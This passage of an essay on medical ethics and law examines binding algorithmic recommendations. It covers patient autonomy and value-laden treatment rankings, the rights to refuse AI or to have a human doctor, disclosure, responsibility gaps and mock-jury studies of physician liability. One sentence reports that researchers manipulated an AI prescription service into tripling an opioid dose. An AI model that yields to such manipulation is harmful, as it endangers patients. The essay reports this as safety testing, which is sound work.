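Supporters of binding recommendations can reply that a mistake repeated across thousands of patients is easier to find than many different mistakes by individual physicians. Suppose a careful physician injures 2 per cent of her patients and a careless one injures 4 per cent. If each treats 50 patients a year, that is an average of one injury a year for the first and two for the second. But the careful physician has about a 26 per cent chance of injuring two or more in a given year, so one year's results can't reliably tell them apart. If a program used for 10,000 patients injures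 400 when 200 injuries would be expected, chance is not a plausible explanation.

Researchers can also test a program on invented patients, as they did to find the cancer fault, but nobody could run a transplant surgeon's private judgement through thousands of cases. Patients can test a program too. Meredith used a web page that calculates the liver score, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, to see how much her age counted against her.

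When an error in a formula is discovered, it may even be possible to compensate some of the patients it harmed. American laboratories long used an equation that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so many of these patients joined the transplant list late. In 2023 the national transplant network required hospitals to recalculate their waiting times. By March 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had been credited with an average of about two years of lost waiting time. Nobody could have compensated patients in this way if the delays had come from thousands of separate decisions by their doctors.

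However, finding an error doesn't mean anyone will correct it. The liver service removed the faulty 2019 update in eight days, but it heard the objection to the five-year limit in 2015 and was still preparing a redesign at the end of 2025. The update was plainly a malfunction, whereas the limit was a design choice that people could defend, and some patients would lose their place on the list if it changed. There were also practical obstacles. PSC Support complains that the service had still not made changes it agreed to more than five years earlier, and asks for better computer systems. By contrast, a physician who thinks she has made a mistake can treat her next patient differently without waiting for a committee.

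Someone also has to notice errors before they can be corrected, and physicians have less reason to object once objecting can't change the decision. A hospital with binding doses could still collect objections, as the developers of the insulin program did. It could ask physicians to record when they would have chosen a different dose and why, then check what happened to those patients. If the liver service had kept such a record, it might have noticed sooner that patients with cancer were not getting livers.

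## What limits on the physician mean for the patient's autonomy

If a hospital's program makes a binding recommendation for chemotherapy, the physician may not propose anything else, but the patient can still refuse. Some bioethicists still think that limiting physicians limits patients too, because patients rely on physicians to fit treatment to each patient's priorities. The worry is more serious for cancer care than for an insulin drip, because two patients with the same tumour may want different things from treatment.

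### The goal inside a ranking

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall set out this worry in 2019. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that read a cancer patient's record and sorted the possible treatments into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Which treatment is best for a patient depends partly on what the patient values.
2. Watson ranked treatments by a single built-in goal, longer life.
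3. Some patients do not share that goal. One person with a terminal illness wants more chemotherapy, while another wants comfort.
4. Nothing in the ranking encouraged physicians and patients to notice the value judgement, so they might take it for the correct answer.
5. Relying on such rankings therefore risks replacing "doctor knows best" with "computer knows best".

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines paternalism as acting in someone's best interests against their expressed preference. McDougall's worry is slightly different, because a patient who never learns that the ranking has a goal may never express a preference.

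She was writing about advice, which a physician can reject. If a hospital made the ranking binding, a physician who knew that a patient cared most about comfort could not act on that knowledge.

Physicians often disagreed with Watson. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* covers 26 studies that compared its recommendations with those of hospital cancer teams. Agreement ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 per cent and was generally lower for older patients and those with advanced disease. These are often the patients who would have to give up the most comfort to live longer. But agreement was also lower where hospitals could not get the recommended drugs, so the figures don't show how many disagreements concerned values.

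Values can affect dosing too. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, gives the example of DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses to control diabetics' blood sugar. Some diabetics would accept higher readings in return for fewer dangerous lows.

### How the patient's values can reverse a ranking

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 70-year-old man with advanced cancer can have an intensive treatment or a mild one. With the intensive treatment he would live 24 months on average, 14 of them with severe side effects. With the mild treatment he would live 16 months, 2 of them with severe side effects. A program could score each treatment like this:

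score = months lived − k × months with severe side effects.

Here k is the share of a month's value lost to the side effects. A month of constant nausea has the same value as a good month if k is 0 and no value if k is 1.

A designer who cares only about survival sets k at 0. The intensive treatment then scores 24 and the mild one 16. But the man tells his physician that a month with severe side effects would be worth only a quarter of a good month to him, so his k is 0.75:

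intensive: 24 − 0.75 × 14 = 13.5

mild: 16 − 0.75 × 2 = 14.5.

The ranking has reversed, although the medical facts have not changed. The two treatments score the same when 24 − 14k = 16 − 2k, or k = 2/3, so a patient should prefer the mild treatment if the side effects remove more than two-thirds of a month's value.

If the hospital has made the designer's ranking binding, the physician must propose the intensive treatment. The man can refuse it. If the rule then lets her offer the next treatment on the list, he gets the mild one, provided he knew enough to refuse. If the rule doesn't allow that, refusing leaves him with no treatment. His right to refuse lets him avoid the intensive treatment but doesn't entitle him to the mild one.

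Some patients can't refuse. The woman on the ventilator in the earlier insulin example may be too ill to speak. Her family could object on her behalf, but they are unlikely to know that a nurse is about to stop her feeding, so the physician may be the only person who objects.

### Putting the patient's preferences into the program

Developers could let patients adjust how a program makes its recommendations. McDougall called for "value-flexible" programs, whose rankings would follow each patient's goals. In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replies that her complaint concerns one version of one product. He argues that programs that learn from large amounts of data are well placed to take individual values into account, and certainly better placed than overworked oncologists. The two disagree less about what such programs could do than about how worrying the existing one was.

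Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest measuring a program's effect on patients' autonomy by value-congruence, the match between what patients say matters to them and what they choose. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids, such as leaflets that help people choose between treatments. A hospital could randomly give some patients a fixed ranking of treatments and others a ranking based on their own answers, then compare the two groups. If both groups' choices matched their values equally well, there would be much less reason for McDougall's worry.

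The test assumes that patients know what they value, and many people facing cancer for the first time do not. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes several ways for a doctor to help. In the informative model, the doctor supplies the facts and the patient supplies the values. In the interpretative model, the doctor helps the patient work out those values, and in the deliberative model they reason about the choice together. Asking a patient to type in a value for k suits only the informative model. Patients who are unsure of their values first need to talk with a physician, who can help them even if she may not alter the program's estimates.

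Some goals also don't fit into a single number. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a patient, Alice, who will put up with severe discomfort if chemotherapy lets her live to see her granddaughter's birth. An extra month matters far more to her if it includes the birth. Her physician, Bob, thinks chemotherapy suits her values. A program trained to maximize years of life might still recommend palliative care if it estimated that even chemotherapy would not keep her alive long enough.

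According to the article, knowing what an opaque program was trained to maximize doesn't help Bob decide whether to follow its recommendation. This is slightly too strong, since he at least learns what to ask. But he does need more than a recommendation. If the program showed Alice's chance of living until the due date with each treatment, she could decide for herself whether chemotherapy was worth it.

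Showing the estimates separately would also help with a problem Di Nucci raises at the end of his reply. He fears that a program that mixes the patient's values into its calculations may give advice that is opaque and no longer purely medical. A physician who saw only a single score couldn't tell whether a treatment ranked first because it worked better or because of something the patient had said.

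Gerdes defends rankings that don't use the patient's preferences. Her example is XDECIDE, a program for cancer care. Human experts discuss its rankings, and the patient and the oncologist each receive the final report and can name the treatment they prefer. Gerdes argues that a patient given the treatments in random order would have to ask the physician to compare them pair by pair. Five treatments make ten pairs, which may overwhelm a frightened patient. A ranked list gives the patient a starting point, and the patient can then reorder it with the oncologist.

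Gerdes is right that too much information can also take away a patient's control. She also suggests that a ranking can reflect what a rational person would consider in their own interest, but rational people differ on what that is. In the cancer example, a patient whose k is 0.5 should choose the intensive treatment (17 against 15), while the man whose k is 0.75 should choose the mild one. A list headed "longest survival first", with the expected months of side effects beside each treatment, would save both patients effort without hiding the goal of the ranking.

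### Physicians have values too

Di Nucci also accuses McDougall of objecting to framed choices and pressure on patients only when they come from a machine, though physicians have always used both. Hatherley adds that clinicians differ in how certain they must be before diagnosing an illness, so they too trade missed diagnoses against false alarms by standards the patient never sees. McDougall accepts that many treatment decisions are not shared with the patient even without AI.

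A physician with complete discretion might never mention the mild treatment because she believes people should fight cancer for as long as they can. Her freedom would then limit her patient's choice as much as the program's ranking would. He could look for another oncologist, if he lives near one, whereas every hospital in the country might use the same program. But patients' groups can criticize a program's goal if it is written down, while the oncologist may not realize that she has a goal.

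Di Nucci's main reply is that Watson only gives advice, while the physician and patient decide. Hatherley similarly thinks the threat to patients is negligible as long as the clinician knows which values the program contains and decides together with the patient. Both replies assume that the physician can depart from the recommendation, so they do not defend a program whose ranking she must follow.

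A hospital can avoid the problem by requiring the physician to use the program's estimates of survival and side effects, even when her own experience suggests other figures, while letting the patient's k determine the ranking. Her patient would gain control even though she lost discretion. If the hospital instead fixed k for everyone and let her override the result, her patient would be better off only if she used the override to follow his values rather than her own.

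### Refusing the algorithm

Besides the right to refuse a treatment, patients may want the right to keep algorithms out of their care, to have a human physician, or to follow the algorithm when the physician disagrees with it. A hospital could grant any one of these three rights and deny the others.

In 2020, the Danish philosopher Thomas Ploug and the bioethicist Søren Holm defended a patient's right to keep algorithms out of diagnosis and treatment planning. They appealed to the physician's role in helping patients form their preferences, to the bias and opacity of algorithms, and to patients' rational concerns about AI's effects on society. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they explain that the right lets patients insist that physicians alone make the diagnosis or plan the treatment, but does not cover all equipment containing AI. They now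 think its best justification is political, because it lets citizens act on reasonable fears about AI's future role.

Hatherley objects that patients have reasonable fears about many things in medicine, such as how insurers manage care, and have no general right to opt out of them. The right to refuse would also become expensive if hospitals build machine learning into their scanners and heart monitors, because they would have to run a second set of equipment for patients who object. Ploug and Holm's exception for equipment partly addresses this. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects basing it on rational concerns, because someone would then have to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was rational.

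That last objection seems decisive against asking patients for good reasons. Competent patients can refuse surgery without a good reason, so it would be odd to demand one when they refuse software.

It is harder to settle how far the right extends. Hatherley separates a weak version, which covers diagnosis and planning done entirely by a program, from a strong version, which covers any use of one. He rejects the strong version, and says that supporters of a duty to disclose need it because a clinician always takes part when software only gives advice, so the weak version wouldn't apply. A binding recommendation falls between the two because a physician is present but can't change the result. A patient who objects to decisions made by machines therefore has nearly as much reason to object as if the physician were absent, and the weak version should cover binding recommendations wherever the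 hospital has a reasonable alternative. A patient who uses the right gives up any advantage the program offers, and should be told what that advantage is.

### Having a human physician

A patient may be content for software to choose the dose and still want a person at the bedside. In *Why care resists coding*, Wagner (2026) describes the care that software would lack as responding to a patient's changing needs, attending to the patient as a particular person, and being answerable for how one interprets and meets those needs. In one of his examples, a patient goes home from hospital and receives automated messages asking about pain and fever. The system may catch warning signs and sound reassuring, but nobody notices what the patient leaves out.

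Physicians can do much of this without a veto. A physician who may not change an insulin dose can still explain it, examine the patient and call for help when something looks wrong. Answerability does require a veto, because Wagner expects the responsible person to be able to revise a mistaken response. A physician who could apologize for a mistaken dose but not change it would not meet his standard.

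Patients seem to want both human contact and human oversight of AI. Wagner cites an experiment by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who randomly assigned patients to scenarios involving traditional in-person care, care by a physician using AI, or care by AI alone. The AI-only group reported less trust and satisfaction than the other two groups, and less willingness to use such care in future. Patients preferred human oversight even when the AI could diagnose accurately. Gerdes also cites research in which people wanted healthcare AI to come with explanations, human oversight and someone accountable, although she expects that preferences may shift towards accuracy.

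Neither finding settles what patients would think of binding recommendations. The experiment's three scenarios did not include a physician who explains the program's decision but cannot change it. They also left out long waits for the physician and going without care. People's reactions to a scenario may also differ from what they do when they are ill.

Honoring a patient's right to a human physician also takes time from other people. If a unit has two physicians for forty patients, an hour spent repeating the program's calculation for one patient is an hour not spent on the others. Hospitals can more easily guarantee that a physician will talk to every patient than that a physician will make every decision.

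### Choosing the algorithm over the physician

Sometimes the physician's discretion limits the patient's autonomy. Suppose the program recommends the intensive cancer treatment for a woman who wants to live as long as possible, but her oncologist thinks she is too frail and refuses to give it. If the oncologist is free to override the program, the patient will get the mild treatment unless she can find another doctor who agrees with the recommendation.

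Ploug and Holm sketch a right to be offered an AI diagnosis, even when nobody can explain it the way a physician would explain her own. Their main proposal is a right to an independent second opinion, which another AI system could provide, when a patient's first diagnosis involved AI. They think this protects patients better than a right to refuse AI. Patients who refuse avoid its mistakes but lose its benefits, and fewer will refuse as those benefits grow. A second opinion can correct mistakes without requiring patients to give up AI. Ploug, Holm and several colleagues have since called for a wider set of rights. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* lists explanation, consent and a second opinion among them.

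Consulting a second program is quicker and cheaper than consulting a second physician. Ploug and Holm want this option available in emergencies too, when hurried doctors are most likely to accept a machine's mistake. But two programs trained on the same records may make the same mistake.

Patient autonomy has traditionally meant a right to refuse treatment, not to demand it, so the woman can't require her oncologist to give a drug merely because the software ranked it first. Her claim is stronger if good evidence shows that patients like her do better when physicians follow the program's recommendations than when they revise them, because the oncologist's veto then serves neither her health nor her wishes. Even without such evidence, she can reasonably ask to be told that the program disagrees with her oncologist and to get a second opinion.

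### When the alternative is no care

Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician at UCLA, argued in the Los Angeles Times in April 2026 that cost and a shortage of doctors leave most Americans choosing between AI and no care, rather than between AI and a trusted family doctor. He describes patients running out of essential medicines, and bladder infections spreading to the kidneys because they were not treated promptly. He writes that only 1 per cent of people with heart failure receive the recommended combination of drugs. One in three Americans now asks chatbots about symptoms and care, twice the share of a year earlier. Zikry discloses that he also works for Counsel Health, a company that uses AI to widen access to medicine.

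A right to a human physician does little for patients who have no access to one, and a law requiring a physician to approve every decision might remove the only help they can get. For them, the fair comparison is between using the software and going untreated. Software somewhat worse than a physician could easily be better than no treatment for a simple bladder infection.

Zikry reports that researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose, which is worse than no prescription. He wants independent evidence that such systems are safe before they reach patients, but Utah and some other states are already making them easier to deploy. Widespread use of chatbots is also poor evidence that patients prefer them to doctors, since someone may ask one about chest pain only because they can't get an appointment soon.

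### What patients should be told

Hatherley argues that clinicians do nothing wrong when they use machine learning without telling patients. Many writers hold that clinicians must tell them, and he answers four arguments for that view. His claim covers only programs that advise clinicians and don't keep learning after their release, and he doesn't deny that telling patients might be kind or sensible.

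- Risk. Kiener and others argue that patients should know about the dangers, which include tampering with a program's inputs, failures in unfamiliar hospitals, and bias. Hatherley replies that tampering mainly threatens insurers and is easy to detect. If a program is unreliable or biased, the hospital should fix it or stop using it. He adds that nobody requires physicians to disclose their own racial biases.
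- The right to refuse. Patients can't refuse what they don't know about. Hatherley thinks they have no right to refuse software that only advises, so he rejects this argument as well.
- Relevance to consent. Findley and colleagues argue that clinicians should disclose the use of AI because many patients would change their decision if they knew. Hatherley answers that in a homophobic society many patients might change their decision on learning that their doctor was gay, and this would not oblige the doctor to tell them.
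- Autonomy. Programs may contain values that the patient rejects. So do textbooks, Hatherley replies, and he borrows a list from the legal scholar Glenn Cohen of other things that shape a physician's advice unannounced, including half-remembered lectures and her last 30 patients.

Hatherley's opponents take a more serious view of not telling patients that AI was used. Ursin and colleagues, whom he quotes, say that it "may amount to a form of deceit". Holm (2024), Ploug's co-author, says the minimum that patients may need to know includes the fact that AI was involved and how.

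Hatherley is persuasive about advice that a physician has weighed for herself. But a binding recommendation differs from something she remembers from a lecture, because she can't reject it. If she tells a patient "I recommend this" about a treatment she wasn't allowed to change, he will naturally assume that she has judged it right for him. She should tell him that the hospital's program chose it and whether she agrees. This duty comes from the limit on her judgement, so a compulsory printed protocol would create it too. A hospital that makes recommendations binding must therefore let physicians tell patients when they disagree.

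Patients also need to know what a ranking is designed to achieve. The man with cancer might choose differently if he learned that the list didn't account for side effects, and his reason would not be distrust of machines.

### What consent cannot do

Hatherley fears that when a bad program injures someone, hospitals and developers could deflect blame by pointing out that the patient knew about it. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) develop a similar warning in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. They warn that consent can make permissible what would otherwise be wrong, as when a surgeon cuts into a patient, but it can't make an unsafe program acceptable. Cohen has suggested that the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when a physician lacks good grounds for believing a program's recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London agree that a reasonable patient would want to know this.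 But they argue that asking for consent to a tool the physician has reason to think faulty confuses respect for autonomy with beneficence and justice, the principles that should have kept the tool out of use.

On one view, hospitals should first establish that a program is safe, effective and fair, and only then ask whether patients should have a choice about it. Patients can be given a choice about some uses, such as a chatbot that screens people for depression before a therapy appointment. Other uses are part of how the hospital runs. A sepsis warning system built into the electronic records, for example, monitors every patient, and neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out. Listing the system on an admission form achieves little, because patients rarely read these forms and can only sign them or go elsewhere.

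By this reasoning, a signature collected at the front desk can't justify making insulin doses binding. The hospital has to show that the doses are good, and once it has, it doesn't need the patient's permission for each adjustment of the drip.

The order that Spector-Bagdady and London propose is harder to follow for cancer treatment, because a program's effectiveness depends partly on what patients want from it. A program could pass every test of survival and still rank the wrong treatment first for a patient who cares more about side effects. Someone has to decide which outcomes to measure before any evidence comes in, and patients have good reason to want a say in this.

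## Responsibility for decisions the physician could not change

When a binding recommendation injures a patient, the patient may want to know who is responsible. The physician can truthfully say that she had no choice, and it makes no sense to blame the program. One argument for keeping physicians' discretion starts from this problem:

1. Someone must answer to the patient for every decision about the patient's care.
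2. People can answer only for decisions that they understood and could have changed.
3. A physician bound by an algorithm's recommendation neither understands the decision nor can change it.
4. So either physicians keep their discretion or nobody answers to the patient.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, trace step 2 to Aristotle and describe two conditions for moral responsibility: control over a decision, and enough understanding of it and its likely consequences. A person who lacks either through their own recklessness or negligence is not excused. For example, an insulin program may come with a warning that it doesn't account for interruptions in feeding. A physician who uses the program without reading the warning can't plead ignorance when a patient's blood sugar falls.

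Step 3 conflates losing control with losing understanding. A binding rule takes away only the physician's control. She could read every rule in Morris's insulin program, and she would understand its doses just as well if the hospital made them binding. If a program is opaque but only gives advice, she keeps control without understanding the advice. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (2025) describes the view that opacity removes control as well, because a doctor who can't see how a program reached its diagnosis can't tell how to prevent or correct a mistake. But she can still refuse to act on the diagnosis.

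The conclusion also depends on the premise that only the treating physician could answer to the patient. But the hospital committee that made the recommendation binding could have studied the evidence beforehand, and it can still withdraw the rule.

### Blame, explanation and liability

"Answering" for a decision can mean accepting blame for it, explaining it, or being legally liable for its results. Step 1 is more plausible for some of these meanings than for others.

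Not every injury is somebody's fault. A patient can die of an unpredictable reaction to the right drug, and a well-chosen program can also injure someone. A hospital that insisted on blaming a person each time would sometimes punish the innocent.

Step 1 is much more convincing as a claim about explanation. An injured patient can reasonably expect a person to say what happened, why the hospital relied on the program and what will change. The physician can describe what happened. But if being answerable includes being able to revise a mistaken response, as Wagner argues, a physician bound by the rule can't answer for the hospital's reliance on the program or for what will change. The hospital therefore has to name someone who can suspend or change the rule and who is willing to meet the patient.

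Habli and colleagues point out that legal liability can exist without moral responsibility, and vice versa. An injured patient may need money for further care whether or not anyone deserves blame, and an insurance scheme could pay without establishing who was at fault.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harm that a machine causes and for which no person is responsible. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, summarize his argument as follows. People are morally responsible for what a system does only if they can sufficiently control and predict it. Systems that keep learning as they operate are hard, and sometimes impossible, to control or predict, so when one does harm, there may be no appropriate person to hold responsible.

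In their own example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a program with a better record than his is confident that it is benign. He has disagreed with the program before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the program, he would have kept to his own diagnosis.

Some philosophers deny that such a case leaves a gap in responsibility, partly because they think nobody did wrong if the program met an accepted standard. Just as a factory may be allowed 2.5 per cent defective goods, a program that diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5 per cent of the time might have a tolerable error rate. Lang and colleagues reply that this assumes meeting the accepted standard is morally enough.

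Di Nucci instead holds whoever delegated the task responsible. If clinicians let software run a lottery for scarce treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues answer that the radiologist is using the program to work out what to do, not handing over a decision he has already made. They conclude that he should not take all the blame, because he and the program worked on the problem together.

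This answer works for the radiologist but not for a hospital that makes recommendations binding. Suppose the hospital had forbidden him to order a biopsy whenever the program was confident. The hospital would have delegated the decision, much as the clinicians did in Di Nucci's lottery. It could not know which patients the program would misdiagnose, but with an error rate of 2.5 per cent it could expect about 25 in every 1,000. It can answer for accepting that rate and for allowing no exceptions. Matthias's argument is also weak for a program that does not change after its release, because a hospital can measure how often the program fails. A binding rule may therefore make responsibility clearer than advice does.

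Lang and colleagues identify two gaps in responsibility that are harder to close. Nobody can foresee when an opaque program will be wrong about a patient, and there may be nobody who can explain the error to that patient. They propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and companies each voluntarily accept some responsibility for harm that is not strictly their fault. The weakness of a voluntary scheme is that a distant company can decline more easily than the physician who has to face the patient's family.

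### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, explains that in a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. The Observer cites the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in Uber's self-driving car as examples.

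*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to medicine. A clinician becomes a "liability sink" when she takes on legal liability for a system she doesn't control. In the usual design, a program recommends a decision, and the clinician either accepts it or makes her own. Under guidance from England's National Health Service, a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Yet she may not know, for instance, that a diabetes program is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may lead her to doubt her own judgement.

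The article compares the physician with the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the first impact. The driver could not have taken over safely in that time but would probably still be liable in the United Kingdom. Physicians usually have more time, so the comparison exaggerates their difficulty, though extra time helps little if they cannot check the recommendation.

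English law also makes the clinician the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the developer has to identify and prove a defect in the program, which is expensive when the program is opaque, and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. Her employer usually pays, under a rule called vicarious liability, but only after she is found at fault.

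*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) argues that holding clinicians liable for a program's mistakes is unfair even if their employer pays the damages, because a lawsuit can still harm their careers and private lives. A developer that never pays for those mistakes also has no reason to make the program better than it needs to be to sell.

### Two ways to be wrong about a thyroid lump

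In the thyroid case from Toro-Tobon and colleagues, where the AI tool suspects cancer and the specialist doesn't, the results of her choice depend on who is right:

| Her choice | The lump is harmless | The lump is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the warning and order a biopsy | The patient has an unnecessary procedure, but she can point to the warning | The patient gets a prompt diagnosis |
| Override the warning | The patient avoids the procedure, and she has spent time justifying her decision | The patient's treatment is delayed, and she may be liable |

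Overriding the tool's warning is the riskier choice for the physician, because if the lump turns out to be cancer, the patient's lawyer can show the warning to the court.

The safest choice for the physician can therefore differ from the best one for the patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delayed diagnosis is nine times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary biopsy. The patient should then have the biopsy if the chance of cancer is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. For the physician, a lawsuit over a missed cancer might be 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so she is better off ordering one whenever the chance is above 1 / (1 + 49), or 2 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, she is better off ordering a biopsy that the patient should not have.

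Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. They think this makes busy clinicians the "final guarantors" of systems whose errors they can't reliably detect. Some psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expected to bear this responsibility. One predicted that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would be "still the psychiatrist's fault". Others worried about their legal position if they disagreed with the software.

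### When discretion exists only on paper

Discretion that the specialist can't safely use is worse for her than none, because it makes her responsible for the decision without giving her real control over it. If the hospital made the tool's warnings binding, she would have to order the biopsy, and if it injured the patient, she could say that the hospital had required it. Suppose instead that she may override the warning, but has no time to repeat the scan, no information about how often the tool mistakes cysts for cancer, and good reason to fear a lawsuit. She will probably order the same biopsy, but this time the hospital can say that she chose it.

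The patient may still be better off if the physician has the final say. Even hurried clinicians catch some mistakes, as the Kenyan safety review showed. A binding rule also might not protect the physician in court. If official guidance assumes that a professional always makes the final decision, a court might hold her liable for a decision she could not change. A hospital that makes recommendations binding should therefore accept liability for them in writing.

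The physician would remain responsible for whatever she could still control. In the insulin case, she could order an earlier blood test and tell whoever runs the program about the planned stop in feeding. The binding rule would be a poor excuse for doing neither.

Another solution is to give the physician more real control. Lawton and colleagues suggest programs that predict the results of each option, such as a diabetic's risk of a heart attack with and without insulin, without recommending one. The clinician would then weigh the predictions with the patient, much as she weighs colleagues' opinions now. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would accept liability more readily for decisions made this way. However, patients would lose any benefit of a firm recommendation.

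### Who else could answer

A tool can't take over a clinician's accountability, as Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue, but a hospital with a binding rule can. In *The Doctor Is Still the Boss in the AI Era*, Tomlin (2023) quotes hospital ethicist Virginia Bartlett as saying that people are responsible both for how AI is made and for how it is used. The subtitle makes the stronger claim that clinicians should always keep liability for their tools, but Bartlett's remark doesn't support it, because the people who make the tools are usually not clinicians.

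Responsibility could instead fall on whoever could have prevented the particular mistake. If a developer knew that its insulin program failed during interruptions in feeding and told nobody, the developer should answer for the resulting injuries. If the hospital knew and made the doses binding anyway, the hospital should answer for them. If a nurse typed 78 instead of 178, the program and the rule may have played no part in the mistake, although a good program might have flagged the number.

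*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) proposes holding developers liable when an autonomous tool causes harm despite correct use, and clinicians liable when they use an assistive tool, because they can assess the case independently. A binding recommendation doesn't fit either category well, because the physician can assess the case but can't change the decision. That reason for holding her liable therefore no longer applies, and the hospital or the developer should be liable, as with an autonomous system.

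This division also gives developers a reason to describe their products as assistive. Lawton and colleagues report that a program is already cheaper and quicker to bring to market when it is sold as clinical support rather than as a diagnostic system. They also describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to share the risk through a common insurance scheme, which would weaken that incentive.

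Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, would treat the physician and the AI as a single unit responsible for the diagnosis. But only the physician can apologize, lose a licence or appear in court. Unless the unit also includes the developer or hospital, the physician would again absorb the liability for its errors.

### How mock juries judge physicians

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law might discourage physicians from following unusual AI advice, because courts favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 on a sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. A program recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard one of 4,500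 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The average ratings were:

| Dose the physician gave | Program recommended this dose | Program recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

The program's agreement with the physician raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the physician gave. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Participants were also more lenient towards physicians who had accepted the program's bad advice than towards those who had rejected its good advice.

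Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there than laypeople's. The American results followed the same pattern, but the program's agreement added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in 2020. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. The German physicians gave an average of 6.03 to colleagues who accepted standard advice and 5.31 to those who rejected it.

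Whether the physician accepted or rejected nonstandard advice did not matter significantly in any of the three groups. So a physician seems to take little extra legal risk by rejecting nonstandard advice, but more by rejecting standard advice.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein's team at the university, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had overlooked something on a scan. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. When participants learned how often the AI's "no bleed" results were wrong, the share siding with the patient after both the AI and the radiologist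 had missed the bleed fell from half to a third.

The same team later tested whether the order of work matters, asking 282 participants to judge a radiologist who again overruled a correct AI warning. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9 per cent when he had read it both before and after. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the problem.

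A hospital might adopt double reading for this reason, but protecting radiologists from lawsuits does not necessarily improve care. The patient in the experiment suffered the same brain damage either way. People who commit to an answer first tend to accept less AI advice, good or bad, so double reading could lead radiologists to reject more correct warnings.

These experiments have limits. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case together, and most claims settle before trial. Every scenario also began with an injured patient, as real lawsuits do, because a physician who rightly overrides a false alarm has no injured patient to sue her. If she overrides 100 warnings and is right 95 times, a court may hear only about the other five. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's colleagues,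 said that such pressures discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests.

### Must a competent physician follow the machine?

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once a machine is demonstrably better at a kind of diagnosis, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology", and they warned of over-reliance on machine learning as a result. The mock-jury experiments partly support the prediction, since jurors punished physicians for rejecting AI advice, but none tested whether jurors would find a physician negligent for not using AI at all.

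In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that English law should not oblige a doctor to follow a program just because it has a better average record. Under the *Bolam* case of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. *Bolitho* added in 1997 that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz argues that before a doctor can be obliged to follow a program, it also needs regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. The program must suit the patient, and the doctor must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation.

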